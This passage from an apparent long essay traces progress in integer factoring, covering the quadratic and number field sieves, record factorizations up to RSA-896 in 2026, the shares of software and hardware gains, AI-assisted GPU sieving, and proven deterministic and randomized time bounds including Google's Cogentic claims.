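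Programmers also learned to keep "almost" useful numbers, those with one or two primes too large for the list. Multiplying two numbers that share the same large prime makes that prime's exponent even. Lenstra estimates that allowing one large prime speeds up factoring by about 2.5 times, and allowing a second by another 2 to 2.5 times, for a total of five- or sixfold. The running-time formula is still L[1/2, 1], because these speedups are included in the o(1) term. The length of the largest number factored more than doubled during the 1980s, and much of that gain came from changes that don't appear in running-time formulas.

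### The number field sieve

By the late 1980s several quite different algorithms had the same estimated time, L[1/2, 1]. Lenstra recalls a growing suspicion that nobody would ever do better. The number field sieve did better by using auxiliary numbers less than half as long as N.

The user chooses a polynomial f of degree d and a whole number m for which f(m) is a multiple of N. For each pair of whole numbers a and b, the program tests two numbers, a − bm and bᵈ × f(a/b), and discards the pair unless both have only small prime factors.

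Boudot and colleagues demonstrate this on N = 2021, using f(x) = x² + 15x + 7 and m = 38. The pair a = 6, b = 1 gives 6 − 38 = −32, which is −2⁵, and 36 + 90 + 7 = 133, which is 7 × 19. They keep the pair because both numbers have only small prime factors. The 133 describes how a − bα factors in an enlarged number system that includes α, a root of f. Replacing α with m turns a − bα into a − bm, and this replacement is consistent modulo N because N divides f(m). A combination of pairs whose product is a square in both systems therefore gives two squares that leave the same remainder when divided by N. In the example these are 1314² and 750², and 1314 − 750 = 564, which shares the factor 47 with 2021.

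This is a laborious way to factor 2021. The quadratic sieve does it with 95 and 380, which are hardly longer than 32 and 133, and needs no enlarged number system. The new method's advantage comes when N is large. By Lenstra's analysis, neither auxiliary number needs to be longer than about 2/d of the length of N. With d = 5, as for RSA-130, that is two-fifths, compared with about half for the quadratic sieve, although two numbers have to qualify instead of one. As N grows, the best choice of d slowly increases and the fraction falls towards zero. The new method therefore lowered a from 1/2 to 1/3, whereas earlier improvements had reduced only the constant or the o(1) term.

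Pollard's original version worked only on numbers of special forms. In 1990 Pollard, Manasse, Arjen Lenstra and Hendrik Lenstra used it to factor 2⁵¹² + 1, a 155-digit number with a convenient polynomial, x⁵ + 8. Other mathematicians then removed the restriction, and by 1993 at least two groups had published programs for the general method.

| Method | Idea | Early program | First record |
|---|---|---|---|
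| Continued fractions | 1931 | 1970 | 39 digits, 1970 |
| Quadratic sieve | 1981, or 1977 for the linear sieve | 1981–1983 | 69 digits, by February 1984 |
| Quadratic sieve with many polynomials | mid-1980s | about 1986 | records from about 1986, 100 digits in 1988 |
| Number field sieve | 1988 | 1990 for special numbers, by 1993 for all | 130 digits, April 1996 |

The delay between idea and record ranges from about three to 39 years, and it depends on what counts as the idea. Boudot and colleagues date the methods by publication (1975, 1982 and 1993). By those dates, the number field sieve took three years to set a record instead of eight.

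### Where the two sieves cross

RSA-129 fell to the quadratic sieve on 2 April 1994, and RSA-130 to the number field sieve on 10 April 1996. The running-time formulas roughly predict a changeover at this size. Setting L[1/2, 1] equal to L[1/3, 1.923] and dropping the lower-order terms gives

ln N ÷ ln ln N = 1.923⁶ ≈ 50.6

The solution is ln N ≈ 286, or a number of about 125 digits. Above this crossover size the number field sieve's advantage keeps growing:

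| Digits | Quadratic sieve's work ÷ number field sieve's work | When the record reached this size |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05 | about 1980 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 1988 |
| 125 | 1.0 | April 1994 |
| 130 | 1.3 | April 1996 |
| 155 | 4 | August 1999 |
| 200 | 30 | May 2005 |
| 250 | 270 | February 2020 |
| 260 (RSA-260) | 420 | 3 September 2026 |
| 270 (RSA-896) | 650 | 19 September 2026 |
| 617 (RSA-2048) | 800 million | not yet |

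Between 1996 and 2026, the calculated advantage at the then-current record size doubled about every three and a half years. This required no new discovery, because the records moved to larger numbers and the way the advantage grows with size was already known in 1993.

Speedups of several hundred times also look smaller when converted into digits. By the same formulas, the computation needed to factor a 250-digit number with the number field sieve would be enough to factor a 211-digit number with the quadratic sieve. This 39-digit difference built up over the 24 years after 1996, an average of about 1.6 digits a year.

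### How far the formulas can be trusted

The simplified formulas give badly wrong counts of operations. Boudot and colleagues factored RSA-240 in 953 core-years on 2.1-gigahertz processors, or about 6 × 10¹⁹ clock cycles. L[1/3, 1.923] gives a figure nearly 4,000 times higher. They divide the formula by about that amount before using it to project the computation needed to factor longer keys.

Some of the error cancels when one formula is divided by the other, but not all of it. Lenstra gives the work of collecting auxiliary numbers, in MIP-years, for several factorings of the 1990s:

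| Digits | Quadratic sieve | Number field sieve |
|---|---|---|
| 116 | 400 | 220 |
| 119 | | 250 |
| 120 | 825 | |
| 129 | 5,000 | |
| 130 | | 550 |

Converted into instructions, the quadratic sieve's 5,000 MIP-years for RSA-129 is about a quarter of the formula's value. The number field sieve's 550 for RSA-130 is about one thirty-fifth. The simplified formulas therefore understate the newer method's advantage near the crossover. Pomerance says RSA-130 took about 15% of the time the quadratic sieve would have needed, which is an advantage of nearly seven times, and extrapolating from Lenstra's figures gives eleven. The formulas give 1.3. (Lenstra considers MIP-years a not very accurate measure, so the gap between seven and eleven is no surprise.)

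The real crossover also came earlier than 125 digits. At 116 digits, the number field sieve needed only about half as much work as the quadratic sieve, even though its settings for that number were poorly chosen. Thomé still recommended the quadratic sieve in 2022 for numbers below 100 to 120 digits, Boudot and colleagues put the crossover at about 100 digits, and Bernstein in 2006 put it near 2³⁰⁰, which has 91 digits. The crossover has no single value because it depends on how well each program is written.

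The estimate of a 270-fold advantage at 250 digits is probably too low. If the formulas are off by the same factor at 250 digits as at 130, using Pomerance's figure of 15% for 130 digits, the advantage is about 1,400-fold. This calculation extrapolates the formulas much further than the short extrapolations Lenstra accepts.

Running-time formulas can be very accurate for small increases in the number of digits. The quadratic sieve's formula predicts that going from 116 to 129 digits multiplies the work by about 12, and in Lenstra's data the work rose by a factor of 12.5. The number field sieve's formula predicts an eightfold increase from 116 to 130 digits, but the work rose by a factor of only 2.5, mostly because the method was still new and programmers were improving it quickly.

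### Was the change of method a jump?

The size record rose by four digits a year from 1988 to April 1994, then by only one digit in the next two years. At the earlier rate, that digit would have come almost two years sooner, so the new record was not a jump.

The step from RSA-129 to RSA-130 understates the improvement, because the team that factored RSA-130 used much less computing than others had used on RSA-129. With the 5,000 MIP-years used for RSA-129, the number field sieve of 1996 could have factored a number of roughly 142 to 146 digits, depending on whether one uses Pomerance's or Lenstra's comparison. That would have been a step of 13 to 17 digits, or one to two years ahead of trend after subtracting the two-year wait, which is still far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

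The later records moved away from the old trend gradually. RSA-130 was seven digits below a line that starts at RSA-129 and rises four digits a year. RSA-155 was four digits above the line in August 1999, RSA-200 was 27 above in May 2005, and RSA-768 was 40 above in December 2009. Forty digits is ten years of progress at the earlier rate, but no single record was a jump that large. Some of that lead came from faster machines and larger budgets rather than the algorithm. Progress slowed after 2009, which removed most of the lead. RSA-260 was only about one digit above the line on 3 September 2026, and RSA-896, the 270-digit number that Weis factored 16 days later, was 11 above.

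A single change of method cut the work needed to factor a 130-digit number by a factor of seven to eleven. Whether this was a jump depends on how fast the work had been falling before, and the few figures from the quadratic sieve era are too scattered to give a reliable rate. Someone tracking only the size of the largest number factored would have missed the saving.

The rise was also gradual partly because of timing. Pollard had the idea for the number field sieve in 1988, when the largest number factored had 106 digits, close to the crossover. Suppose nobody had thought of it until 2020, and the same computing power had carried the quadratic sieve to 211 digits by then. Switching methods would have added 39 digits at once. Progress from 106 to 211 digits averages 3.3 digits a year, so the new record would have been about 12 years ahead of trend, which counts as a jump by AI Impacts' test.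 Using the advantage of 1,400 instead of 270 makes it about 16 years. One conceptual breakthrough can therefore produce a gradual curve or a jump, depending on how far records have passed the crossover when it arrives. The history of the number field sieve is good evidence that a better growth rate need not cause a jump, but much weaker evidence that the next such improvement won't.

### Improvements since 1996

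Since RSA-130 was factored, people have improved each part of the number field sieve but have not replaced the method. The first part is choosing a polynomial. Many polynomials are valid for a given N, but some produce auxiliary numbers that are much more likely to have only small prime factors. Montgomery and Brian Murphy developed a better way to find these polynomials in 1998 and 1999, and teams used it for RSA-140 and RSA-155. For RSA-240, Boudot and colleagues spent 76 of their 953 core-years choosing the polynomial.

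Collecting pairs took most of the rest, 794 core-years. Programs now collect them by fixing a fairly large prime q and examining only pairs for which q divides one of the two auxiliary numbers. Dividing by q leaves a smaller number, which is more likely to qualify, and different machines can work on different values of q. Davis and Holdridge introduced this technique for the quadratic sieve in the early 1980s. Boudot and colleagues used about 300 million values of q. For the larger values, they sieved only one of the two auxiliary numbers and factored the other by a different method.

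The linear algebra has grown even faster than the numbers being factored. For RSA-129, the list had about 524,000 primes, and finding the right combination took 45 hours on a parallel computer with 16,384 processors. A better algorithm soon brought that below 10 hours on the same machine. For RSA-240, Boudot and colleagues solved a system with 282 million rows, which took 83 core-years. Nearly all the entries in these systems are zero because each auxiliary number has few prime factors, and the methods that Boudot's team and others use depend on this.

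Some of these refinements, too, help only with numbers above a certain size. Boudot and colleagues say one reason to attempt a record is to test "folklore ideas" that become competitive only for huge numbers. Specialists can know about such an improvement for years before anyone factors a number large enough for it to help.

The formula has barely changed. Bernstein describes a variant of the number field sieve that lowers the constant from 1.923 to 1.902 and leaves a at 1/3. Ignoring lower-order terms, the variant would be not quite twice as fast at 250 digits. In 2021, Boudot and colleagues still used the version with 1.923 to project how much computation it would take to factor keys of up to 8,192 bits. No public general-purpose method for ordinary computers has lowered a below 1/3.

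## How much of the gain came from software and how much from hardware

Eric Lu and Stephen Weis set the two records of September 2026 with the number field sieve, an algorithm that dates from 1988. They changed the hardware, each moving an existing program from ordinary processors to graphics processors (GPUs) with help from AI systems. This made sieving several times cheaper, perhaps ten times, and neither computation clearly cost more at market prices than factoring RSA-250 did in 2020.

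### Separating the causes of a larger record

A team can factor a larger number because it has a better algorithm, better code for the old algorithm, cheaper computers or a bigger budget. The size record alone doesn't show which of these caused the gain, so telling them apart requires a comparison that holds something fixed.

One option is to compare factorizations of the same number. In 1993 and 1994, about 600 volunteers spent more than half a year factoring RSA-129 on about 1,600 computers. In 2015 Nathaniel McHugh repeated the factorization in about a day on rented cloud computers, for about $30. He used the number field sieve instead of the quadratic sieve, and he had newer code and faster machines. All three changes contributed to the improvement, but a bigger budget can't explain it.

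Timings for RSA-100 show how much of a gain can come from using more cores. In 2009 a single-core 2.2-gigahertz processor took four hours to factor RSA-100. In 2025 a quadratic sieve program running on 32 server cores took 108 seconds, which is 133 times faster. But the 2025 run used 58 minutes of processor time across all 32 cores, about a quarter as much as in 2009. That fourfold gain over 16 years includes both better code and faster cores.

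The other option is to hold the hardware fixed by counting work in years of one particular processor. The numbers being factored then differ in size, but the running-time formula for the number field sieve can correct for that. If the work grows by less than the formula predicts, the software has probably improved.

### How much computing each record took

The table gives the reported computing for most of the records since 1991.

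| Record | Year | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| 116 digits | 1991 | 400 MIP-years |
| RSA-120 | 1993 | about 830 MIP-years |
| RSA-129 | 1994 | 5,000 MIP-years |
| RSA-130 | 1996 | 550 MIP-years |
| RSA-140 | 1999 | 2,000 MIP-years |
| RSA-155 | 1999 | 8,000 MIP-years |
| RSA-200 | 2005 | about 75 core-years (2.2 GHz Opteron) |
| RSA-768 | 2009 | almost 2,000 core-years (2.2 GHz Opteron) |
| RSA-240 | 2019 | 953 core-years (2.1 GHz Xeon) |
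| RSA-250 | 2020 | 2,700 core-years (2.1 GHz Xeon) |
| RSA-260 | 2026 | 13.5 GPU-years |
| RSA-896 | 2026 | about 30 GPU-years |

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, estimated that the computing power used to set factoring records rose about 10,000-fold over two decades, but found it unclear how much of the increase was due to hardware progress.

Whether this growth required more money depends on how fast computing became cheaper. If the price halved every 18 months, it fell about ten-thousand-fold in twenty years, and budgets could have stayed flat. On his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson estimates a slower fall, about a millionfold in four decades. At that rate, the price fell about a thousandfold in twenty years, and teams would have had to spend about ten times more per record.

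Even when the growth in computing is known, software's share of the gain depends on whether software or computing is counted first. The record doubled from 116 digits in January 1991 to 232 in December 2009. If teams had used ten thousand times more computing but kept the quadratic sieve, they would have reached about 167 digits by its formula. Computing would then get credit for 51 of the 116 new digits and software for the other 65. If they had instead used the software of 2009 with the amount of computing used in 1991, they would have reached about 150 digits, so software would get credit for 34 digits and computing for 82.

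Both calculations are rough because they extrapolate the formulas a long way, but they disagree because the number field sieve's advantage grows with the size of the number. Faster machines could factor larger numbers, which increased the gain from the better algorithm. The percentages credited to software and hardware therefore depend on which improvement is counted first.

### Comparisons on similar hardware

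Software gains are easier to isolate over shorter periods. For two records, the next table compares the growth in work predicted by the number field sieve's formula with the growth that teams reported.

| Records | Years | Predicted growth | Reported growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-130 to RSA-155 | 1996–1999 | 29 times | 15 times |
| RSA-200 to RSA-768 | 2005–2009 | 28 times | 27 times |
| RSA-768 to RSA-240 | 2009–2019 | 2.2 times | 0.5 times |
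| RSA-240 to RSA-250 | 2019–2020 | 2.7 times | 3.1 times |
| RSA-260 to RSA-896 | September 2026 | 2.6 times | 2.2 times |

Between 1996 and 1999, the work grew about half as much as predicted, so software became roughly twice as efficient. This fits the twofold gain that Cavallar and colleagues reported for RSA-140.

By contrast, the step from RSA-200 to RSA-768, at 32 digits the largest in the factoring record, seems to have come almost entirely from using 27 times as much computing. The teams reported both computing times in years on a 2.2-gigahertz Opteron, and the increase almost exactly matches what the formula predicts. Both figures are approximate, but they suggest that better software contributed little.

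Software contributed more than hardware to the gain for RSA-240. Factoring it would have taken about 4,450 core-years if nothing had improved since RSA-768, but it took 953. The team that factored it estimated that better algorithms made the computation three to four times faster and that faster processors contributed a further factor of 1.25 to 1.67. Dividing the total gain of 4.7 by the processor gain leaves 2.8 to 3.7 for software, which is close to the team's estimate.

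*Comparing the Difficulty of Factorization and Discrete Logarithm* (Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues, 2020) also reports a comparison on similar hardware for discrete logarithms, a related problem that secures other encryption systems and can be solved with a version of the number field sieve. Collecting pairs for a 795-bit discrete logarithm took 25% less time than it had for the 768-bit record in 2016. The larger problem should have taken about 2.2 times as long, so the software had become about three times as efficient in three years. Some of the improvements apply only to discrete logarithms, so the figure doesn't transfer exactly to factoring.

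Boudot and colleagues credit careful tuning and ideas that specialists already knew. They built a testing framework that predicted how different settings would affect the computation, including the size of the final system of equations. They also tested auxiliary numbers in large batches by computing the factors each shared with a product of small primes. Nobody had used that technique before in a factoring record for general numbers.

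RSA-250 was factored next, on the same type of processor and with similar settings. Collecting pairs took 2,450 core-years and the linear algebra took 250, according to *RSA-250 Factored* (Schneier, 2020), a post by a security technologist. The two stages together had taken 877 core-years for RSA-240, so the work grew by a factor of 3.1, slightly more than the formula predicts. The computation ran on tens of thousands of machines over a few months, according to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020), a news report on the result.

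These figures help explain why the size record slowed after 2009. Software kept improving, but the amount of computing teams used grew little. RSA-250 took only 1.35 times as many core-years as RSA-768, or about twice as much work after allowing for faster cores. In the two decades before 2009, computing had grown about a hundredfold per decade. If it had kept growing that fast, with a 3.5-fold software gain, the record would have reached about 294 digits by the end of 2019. Extending the 1988 to 2009 trend in digits gives almost the same number, 290.

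A slowly rising size record is weak evidence that factoring is staying expensive. In the decade before Schneier's post, the record rose by only 18 digits while any given number became several times cheaper to factor. A reader commenting on the post took the slow progress on the challenge numbers as confirmation that a 1024-bit number would still cost many millions of dollars to factor, which may well have been true.

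### Eric Lu's factorization of RSA-260

Lu posted a factor of RSA-260 on 3 September 2026 and described his method only as "good old paper and pencil". Scientific American thought the claim was probably a joke and presumed that he had divided RSA-260 by randomly chosen primes until one worked. It also reported that he seemingly hadn't used AI, and that another Cognition engineer said the work may have taken at least seven months of testing primes "by hand".

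Random sampling could not have worked, since there are about 3 × 10¹²⁷ primes with 130 digits, the length of both factors.

Lu published his method on 9 September. According to Root.cz's summary of the write-up, he ran the number field sieve in a heavily optimised version of CADO-NFS, the open-source program that had factored RSA-250, and moved the computationally heavy parts to GPUs. Devin, Cognition's AI coding agent, helped to write and optimise the GPU code, tune the settings and organise the runs. Lu stresses that this was performance engineering and not a new mathematical attack.

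The computation collected 13.85 billion useful pairs, of which 8.3 billion were distinct. These led to a system of equations with 656 million rows, more than twice as many as for RSA-240, and 98.4 billion nonzero entries. The main computation took about two weeks. The whole job used about 4,900 GPU-days, and its division between stages looks much like that of RSA-240:

| Stage | RSA-240, core-years | RSA-260, GPU-days |
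|---|---|---|
| Choosing polynomials | 76 (8%) | 643 (13%) |
| Collecting pairs | 794 (83%) | 3,813 (77%) |
| Linear algebra | 83 (9%) | 467 (9%) |

Linear algebra's share of the total hardly changed, so Lu must have sped up the collection of pairs and the linear algebra by similar amounts. If GPUs had made only the collection faster, linear algebra would have taken up a much larger share.

Lu puts the equivalent cost at about $414,000, at $3.50 per GPU-hour, but he paid much less. A thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News quotes his statement that the job ran "at no marginal cost" on spare computing that Cognition couldn't use for anything else. One participant, who had helped to run distributed computing projects, objected that using idle machines is never free, because modern chips draw far more power when busy. The objection is correct, but the added cost was probably small. At one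 kilowatt per GPU, including cooling, and ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would have cost about $12,000.

Lu also says he made sieving about ten times cheaper than the previous publicly known state of the art. The published figures allow a rough check. The formula implies that RSA-260 takes about 2.6 times as much work as RSA-250, while Thomé expected roughly three times as much. Thomé's estimate may be better, since going from 240 to 250 digits had multiplied the work by 3.1. The 2020 software would therefore have needed between 7,000 and 8,100 core-years for RSA-260. Lu used 13.5 GPU-years, so each GPU did the work of 520 to 600 Xeon cores.

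Lu's sieving cost about $320,000 at his prices, so a tenfold saving implies that the older method would have cost $3.2 million. That works out to five or six cents per core-hour, a plausible price for rented processors, so the tenfold claim is believable.

But the gain looks smaller against a cheaper baseline. Between 2013 and 2014, a project factored another hard number, of 210 digits, spending $7,600 on rented Amazon computers for the sieving. By the formula, sieving for RSA-260 would take about 150 times as much work, or $1.1 million at the same prices and with the same software. That is only about 3.5 times Lu's cost. The formula is unreliable across a gap of 50 digits, and its error between RSA-240 and RSA-250 suggests that the true ratio could be higher. Still, an outsider can confirm only that Lu reduced the cost several-fold.

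### Steve Weis's factorization of RSA-896

Weis credits Claude, Anthropic's AI model, on his own page but doesn't explain the method there. In his announcement on social media, he said Claude had helped him move CADO-NFS to GPUs. He ran it on idle machines for 10 days, with at most 2,048 GPUs at once, and used about 30 GPU-years. That averages about 1,100 GPUs, just over half the maximum, as expected for a job that runs only on idle machines.

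Weis has not given a cost for the computation. At Lu's rate of $3.50 an hour, it would cost about $920,000. According to Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People”* (2026), Weis said the result does not affect the much longer RSA-2048 keys in use today.

By the formula, RSA-896 should take 2.6 times as much work as RSA-260. Weis used 2.2 times as many GPU-years, so he got about 17% more work out of each GPU-year. His code may have been better, or his chips may have been faster. The difference is also small enough to be within the formula's error.

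The two engineers worked at different companies and with different AI systems, yet their computations reached nearly the same efficiency. The saving therefore doesn't seem to depend on a trick that only Lu knew, or on an error in his accounting. On 12 November Lu went on to factor RSA-270, which has as many digits as RSA-896 but is slightly smaller, so the result was not a record.

Others were also moving sieves to GPUs that year. In January 2026 a programmer reported factoring RSA-100 entirely on a consumer graphics card in just under five minutes. Paderborn University's *cuda-mpqs*, a quadratic sieve program, factors RSA-100 in 51 seconds on one H100, a data-centre GPU, and it factored RSA-155 in July 2026. RSA-155 had been the world record 27 years earlier, so the result attracted far less attention than Lu's. It was still a public sign that GPUs could do this work.

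The size of the AI systems' contribution is unknown because neither Lu nor Weis compared his progress with that of a programmer working without them. Skilled people could have written this kind of GPU code earlier, given enough time and a reason. The AI systems may have helped mainly by making a long programming job short enough for one person to attempt.

### Does better hardware produce better algorithms?

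On Overcoming Bias, Hanson asks why algorithms and hardware seem to have improved at similar rates, even though large companies develop chips in a coordinated way while many small groups work on algorithms. He suggests that hardware gains drive algorithm gains. There may always be plenty of ideas for better algorithms, but most are hard to explore on slow machines, and faster machines would let people find the good ones.

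He later added a second possibility, that people already know better algorithms whose large fixed overhead makes them worth using only on big problems. When faster machines make big problems feasible, people switch to these algorithms.

The history of factoring supports the second version well, because the number field sieve's advantage grew as faster machines made it possible to set records with larger numbers. Batch testing is a smaller example, since specialists knew of it before it helped set a record for factoring general numbers.

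The evidence that more computing leads to better algorithms is weaker. If it did so quickly, software efficiency should have risen between 2005 and 2009, when the computing behind the record grew 27-fold, but it hardly changed. In the following decade, computing per record roughly doubled and software became three to four times more efficient. The improvements may have followed the hardware after a delay, but a theory that allows any delay is hard to test with five or six records.

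Hanson also used his theory to predict that algorithms that run in parallel would keep improving and that progress in others would slow. His reason was that single processors had stopped getting faster at the old rate, while machines with many processors working in parallel kept improving. Sieving is easy to run in parallel, and it did keep improving. Factoring offers no good example of a serial algorithm for comparison, so it tests only half of the prediction.

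The 2026 records support part of the theory, since Lu and Weis could not have made their gains without cheap and powerful GPUs. But the records count against Hanson's inference that subsidies should go to hardware because better algorithms will follow anyway, "if just a bit later". Companies had been selling GPUs for general computing for well over a decade before anyone publicly set a factoring record by sieving on them. The delay was probably due to a lack of programming effort, or of anyone with a reason to put in that effort.

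### Was 2026 a jump?

The RSA-260 and RSA-896 computations were not unusually large in terms of spending. Their estimated costs, $414,000 and $920,000, are in about the same range as those for RSA-250. At five cents per core-hour, RSA-250's 2,700 core-years come to about $1.2 million, and at the 2014 project's rate, its sieving alone would have cost about $440,000. Access to idle GPUs mattered, and the two engineers paid less than the estimates because their employers already owned or rented the machines.

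Whether the drop in core-years was sudden depends on the trend it is compared with. At this size, a tenfold cut allows the same amount of computation to factor a number about 25 digits longer, which is more than the 20-digit advance from RSA-250 to RSA-896. Between 2009 and 2019, better software and faster cores together cut the core-years needed for a given number by a factor of 4.7. At that rate, a tenfold cut would take 15 years. It came six and a half years after RSA-250, about eight years early, which is just short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a discontinuity.

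Much of the tenfold saving came from the GPUs themselves, which do more arithmetic for the same money. Hanson's long-run figure for hardware is a millionfold fall in cost over forty years, or more than ninefold in six and a half. Measured in dollars against that trend, the saving was not early. Crediting the whole saving to software would put it over the threshold for a jump. Software alone improved three- to fourfold in the decade before RSA-240, and at that rate a tenfold gain takes 17 to 21 years, so the saving would be 10 to 14 years early. If the true saving was closer to the 3.5-fold gain since 2014, it was not a jump on any of these trends.

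The best candidate for a jump in 2026 is therefore the efficiency of publicly known factoring programs, but it is a borderline case that depends on Lu's own estimate of his saving. The gain also came from moving sieving from ordinary processors to GPUs, a switch that teams can make only once, though further tuning may make GPU sieving more efficient.

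## Improvements in what can be proved about factoring time

Between 1977 and early 2020, the largest number factored grew from under 50 digits to 250, while the exponent in the best proven time for factoring without random choices stayed at 1/4. The exponent then fell twice within a few months. For algorithms that may make random choices, the best proven bound dates from 1992. Google published a claimed improvement on 25 November 2026. None of these theorems made factoring faster in practice.

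### Randomized and deterministic algorithms

The running times usually quoted for the quadratic sieve and the number field sieve are heuristic, because they rest on the assumption that the auxiliary numbers behave like random ones. To prove a bound, mathematicians need either new facts about prime factors or an algorithm they can analyse without this assumption.

In 1981 John Dixon analysed a version of Kraitchik's method that picks each x at random, which made its running time provable. The remainders of x² on division by N are then spread out enough to prove how often they have only small prime factors. This gave the first proven subexponential time, with a = 1/2 in L-notation. But the remainders are about as long as N, twice the length of the quadratic sieve's auxiliary numbers, so Dixon's algorithm was slower in practice than the quadratic sieve, which had no such proof.

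A randomized algorithm can take a different time on each run, so its bound is usually on the average time. Its answers can still be certain because it can check the factors before it stops. A deterministic algorithm makes no random choices and must finish within its bound every time. This makes deterministic bounds much harder to prove, and they are far weaker than randomized ones.

### The deterministic exponent

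The table gives the exponent c in deterministic bounds of the form N^c, ignoring logarithmic factors, and the resulting work for a 240-digit number.

| Year | Mathematician | Exponent | Steps for 240 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| | trial division | 1/2 | 10¹²⁰ |
| 1974 | Lehman | 1/3 | 10⁸⁰ |
| 1977 | Strassen, extending Pollard | 1/4 | 10⁶⁰ |
| 2020 | Hittmeir | 2/9 | 10⁵³ |
| 2020 | Harvey | 1/5 | 10⁴⁸ |

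Strassen's method tests possible divisors in blocks. For 8051, whose square root is just under 90, the blocks could be 1 to 10, 11 to 20 and so on up to 81 to 90. Only the product of the numbers in the last block shares a factor with 8051, which is 83. For a large N there are about N^(1/4) blocks of N^(1/4) numbers each. Fast polynomial arithmetic can compute all the products in little more than N^(1/4) steps, although the blocks contain about √N numbers in total.

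Markus Hittmeir and David Harvey searched for the sum of the factors instead. If N is the product of primes p and q, then N + 1 exceeds p + q by (p − 1)(q − 1). For almost any whole number α, raising α to the power N + 1 or to the power p + q therefore leaves the same remainder modulo N. For N = 8051, the exponents are 8052 and 180, which differ by 7872, the number used earlier to find an RSA private exponent. A program can compute the first remainder without knowing the factors, then look for a smaller exponent that gives the same remainder. The search starts at 2√N, the smallest the sum can be. For 8051 this is about 179.5, so the first candidate is 180, which is correct. The factors, 83 and 97, can then be calculated from their sum and product.

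The program can search a range of candidates in about as many steps as the square root of the range's length by storing a table of powers. If p and q are far apart, it first tries small multipliers that bring them closer, an idea from Lehman's method. Hittmeir combined the two techniques to reach an exponent of 2/9, and Harvey improved the combination to reach 1/5.

The series moves in steps partly because money and hardware can't lower a proven exponent, and partly because the exponent doesn't reflect small gains. Bostan, Gaudry and Schost sharpened the bound from Strassen's approach without changing the exponent. *Faster deterministic integer factorization* (Costa and Harvey, 2012) then improved that sharper bound by a factor of √(ln ln N), which is only 2.7 for a 2,048-bit number. In 2018 Hittmeir found a larger saving, still too small to change the exponent. Two years before the exponent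 fell, anyone following these papers had some evidence that the bound could be improved and of who might improve it.

Small refinements resumed after 2020. Harvey and Hittmeir (2021), in *A log-log speedup for exponent one-fifth deterministic integer factorisation*, proved a bound of N^(1/5) (ln N)^(16/5) ÷ (ln ln N)^(3/5), up to a constant factor. Dividing by the last term lowers the bound by a factor of about three at 2,048 bits. Gao and Feng (2025), in *On Factoring and Power Divisor Problems via Rank-3 Lattices*, used a new approach to lower the power of ln N from 16/5 to 13/5 when N is the product of two primes of about the same length. This reduces the bound by a factor of up to about 80 at the same size.

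*Improved deterministic integer factorization by quadratic-image sieving* (November 2026) further reduces the logarithmic factors for all numbers. Its proof only has to cover products of two different primes, because known methods factor numbers with three or more prime factors in about N^(1/6) steps. The hardest case for these algorithms is therefore the kind of number that RSA uses.

AI Impacts' test for jumps gives odd results here. The exponent fell by 1/12 between 1974 and 1977, or 1/36 a year. Hittmeir's improvement was also 1/36, so it came 42 years late on that trend. Harvey's improvement was slightly smaller, but it came a few months after a 43-year plateau ended, so it was about 34 years early on the trend since 1977. On the trend since 1974, it was about nine years early, just below the test's ten-year threshold. With so few data points, these year counts add little to the dates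 themselves.

The 2020 improvement lowered the exponent from 1/4 to 1/5, which cuts the bound for a 240-digit number by a factor of a trillion. But Boudot and colleagues had already factored RSA-240 in 2019 using about 6 × 10¹⁹ clock cycles, and even the new bound is more than 10²⁸ times that number.

### Randomized bounds and Google's claim

Lenstra and Pomerance (1992), in *A rigorous time bound for factoring integers*, proved that a randomized algorithm can factor any number in expected time L[1/2, 1] (ignoring the o(1) term). Pomerance had estimated the same time for a different algorithm, the quadratic sieve, about a decade earlier. By 1993 the number field sieve had a better heuristic time, with 1/3 instead of 1/2 as the first parameter of L, but nobody could prove it.

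On 25 November 2026 Google Research posted six mathematics papers on GitHub. They came from Cogentic, a system built on Google's Gemini 4 model in which some AI agents attempt proofs and others look for errors in them. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026), one 54-page paper presents a randomized factoring algorithm with a proven expected time of L[1/3, 105]. The algorithm tests each factor it finds for primality and checks their product against the original number. According to the documentation, people gave Cogentic only an initial prompt, and it produced both the proof and a formal version in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check each step.

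Google did not release the Lean files with the paper but promised them in a companion publication. No independent mathematician had confirmed the result when Levi wrote *Математика с ИИ ускорилась*, a column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant covering events up to 30 November. Levi contrasts the result with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how primes are distributed, which an Anthropic researcher announced with the company's model Claude. In that case, two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library had the code and said they were fully confident in it.

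Releasing the factoring files would allow a similar check, but reviewers would also have to confirm that the formal statement includes the claimed time limit. Proving that an algorithm always returns correct factors is much easier than proving how quickly it finds them.

Another Cogentic paper would be a bigger advance if it is right. Yang (2026), in *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论*, reports that the 59-page paper claims the first subexponential time for deterministic factoring without unproven assumptions. A subexponential time eventually falls below N^c for every positive c, so the exponent in the earlier table would drop from 1/5 to zero. That would happen about 60 years earlier than the trend since 1974 predicts, and over 160 years earlier than the trend since 1977 predicts. For sufficiently large numbers, the result would also supersede the November refinement of the N^(1/5) bound.

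New facts about primes can improve several proven bounds at once. *A Little Advice Suffices* (November 2026) proves that certain short ranges contain at least a third of the numbers with only small prime factors that would be expected for their length. This gives the hyperelliptic curve method, a special-purpose algorithm, a proven time of about L[1/2, 2], with the smallest prime factor p in place of N. For an RSA number, p is close to √N, so the time is about L[1/2, 1.414] in terms of N, which is worse than the 1992 bound. The theorem relies on an OpenAI result about the Riemann zeta function, but a weaker result of the same type would be enough, and the Riemann hypothesis would give a stronger one.

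### Where the new bound becomes better

Cogentic's constant of 105 is so large that the claimed bound is useless at any practical size. Setting L[1/3, 105] equal to L[1/2, 1] and dropping the o(1) terms gives

ln N ÷ ln ln N = 105⁶ ≈ 1.34 × 10¹²

The solution is ln N ≈ 4.2 × 10¹³, so N has about 18 trillion digits. *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* (Faisal, 2026) gives an equivalent figure, 60 trillion bits, which it attributes to an unnamed independent audit. (Faisal calls the algorithm deterministic, but Exame and Yang both describe it as randomized.) Storing one such number would take about 7.6 terabytes. The claimed improvement therefore begins at a size where both bounds allow about 10 to the power of 16 million steps, more than any computer could ever carry out.

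For a 2,048-bit number, the length of many RSA keys, the same formulas give:

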